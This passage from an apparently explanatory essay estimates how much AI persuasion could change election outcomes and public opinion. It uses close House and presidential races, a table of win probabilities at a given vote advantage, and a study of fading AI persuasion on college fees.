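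Other narrow wins have lasted longer. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican from Iowa, first won her House seat in 2020 by six votes out of nearly 400,000 (Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2022*). She won again in 2022 and, by 799 votes, in 2024, which gave her six years in Congress before she lost by more than nine points in 2026. The effects of winning can also outlast the winner's term. Trump appointed three Supreme Court justices for life after winning an election that a shift of 0.38 points would have reversed. Persuasion that fades within a week can therefore have lasting effects if people vote before it fades.

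### Winning once, winning repeatedly and changing opinion

Deciding one close election takes the smallest effect. In the presidential elections above, the effect needed to change the result ranged from 0.005 to 0.85 percentage points, and it only had to last until people voted. But such a small effect could have changed the result only because the race was already that close.

Winning repeatedly requires a larger advantage, because ordinary changes in public mood move elections by several points. Suppose Ortiz's party averages 50 percent of the vote against its rival over many elections, with a standard deviation of two points. That is slightly more than the variation in the two main parties' shares in presidential elections since 2000. The table shows how much a permanent advantage would help her party if each election were independent of the last.

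| Permanent advantage (percentage points) | Chance of winning one election | Chance of winning five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 16% |
| 2.6 | 90% | 60% |

An advantage of half a point would win her party about one extra election in ten. That is valuable, but the party would still lose four in ten. Winning nine in ten would take an advantage of about 2.6 points in every election, after the rival had responded. The advantage would also have to persist in years like 2026, when the Democrats' share of the House vote was nine points higher than in 2024.

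Changing what most people want is harder than winning a close election. If 40 percent of the public supports a policy, creating a majority means persuading more than ten people in every hundred, or more than one in six of those who don't already support it. The change then has to last for years while opponents argue against it. A party that wins an election by half a point has not changed opinion on that scale, but it may still be able to pass the policy, since a government doesn't need majority support on every issue to act.

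In Chen and colleagues' test on college fees, one conversation with AI immediately raised support by about 20 percentage points. But if only 14 percent of that gain lasted through the following months, as in the contest between AI and expert persuaders, support for the policy would rise by 2.8 points, from 40 percent to about 43, even if every adult in the country had the conversation.
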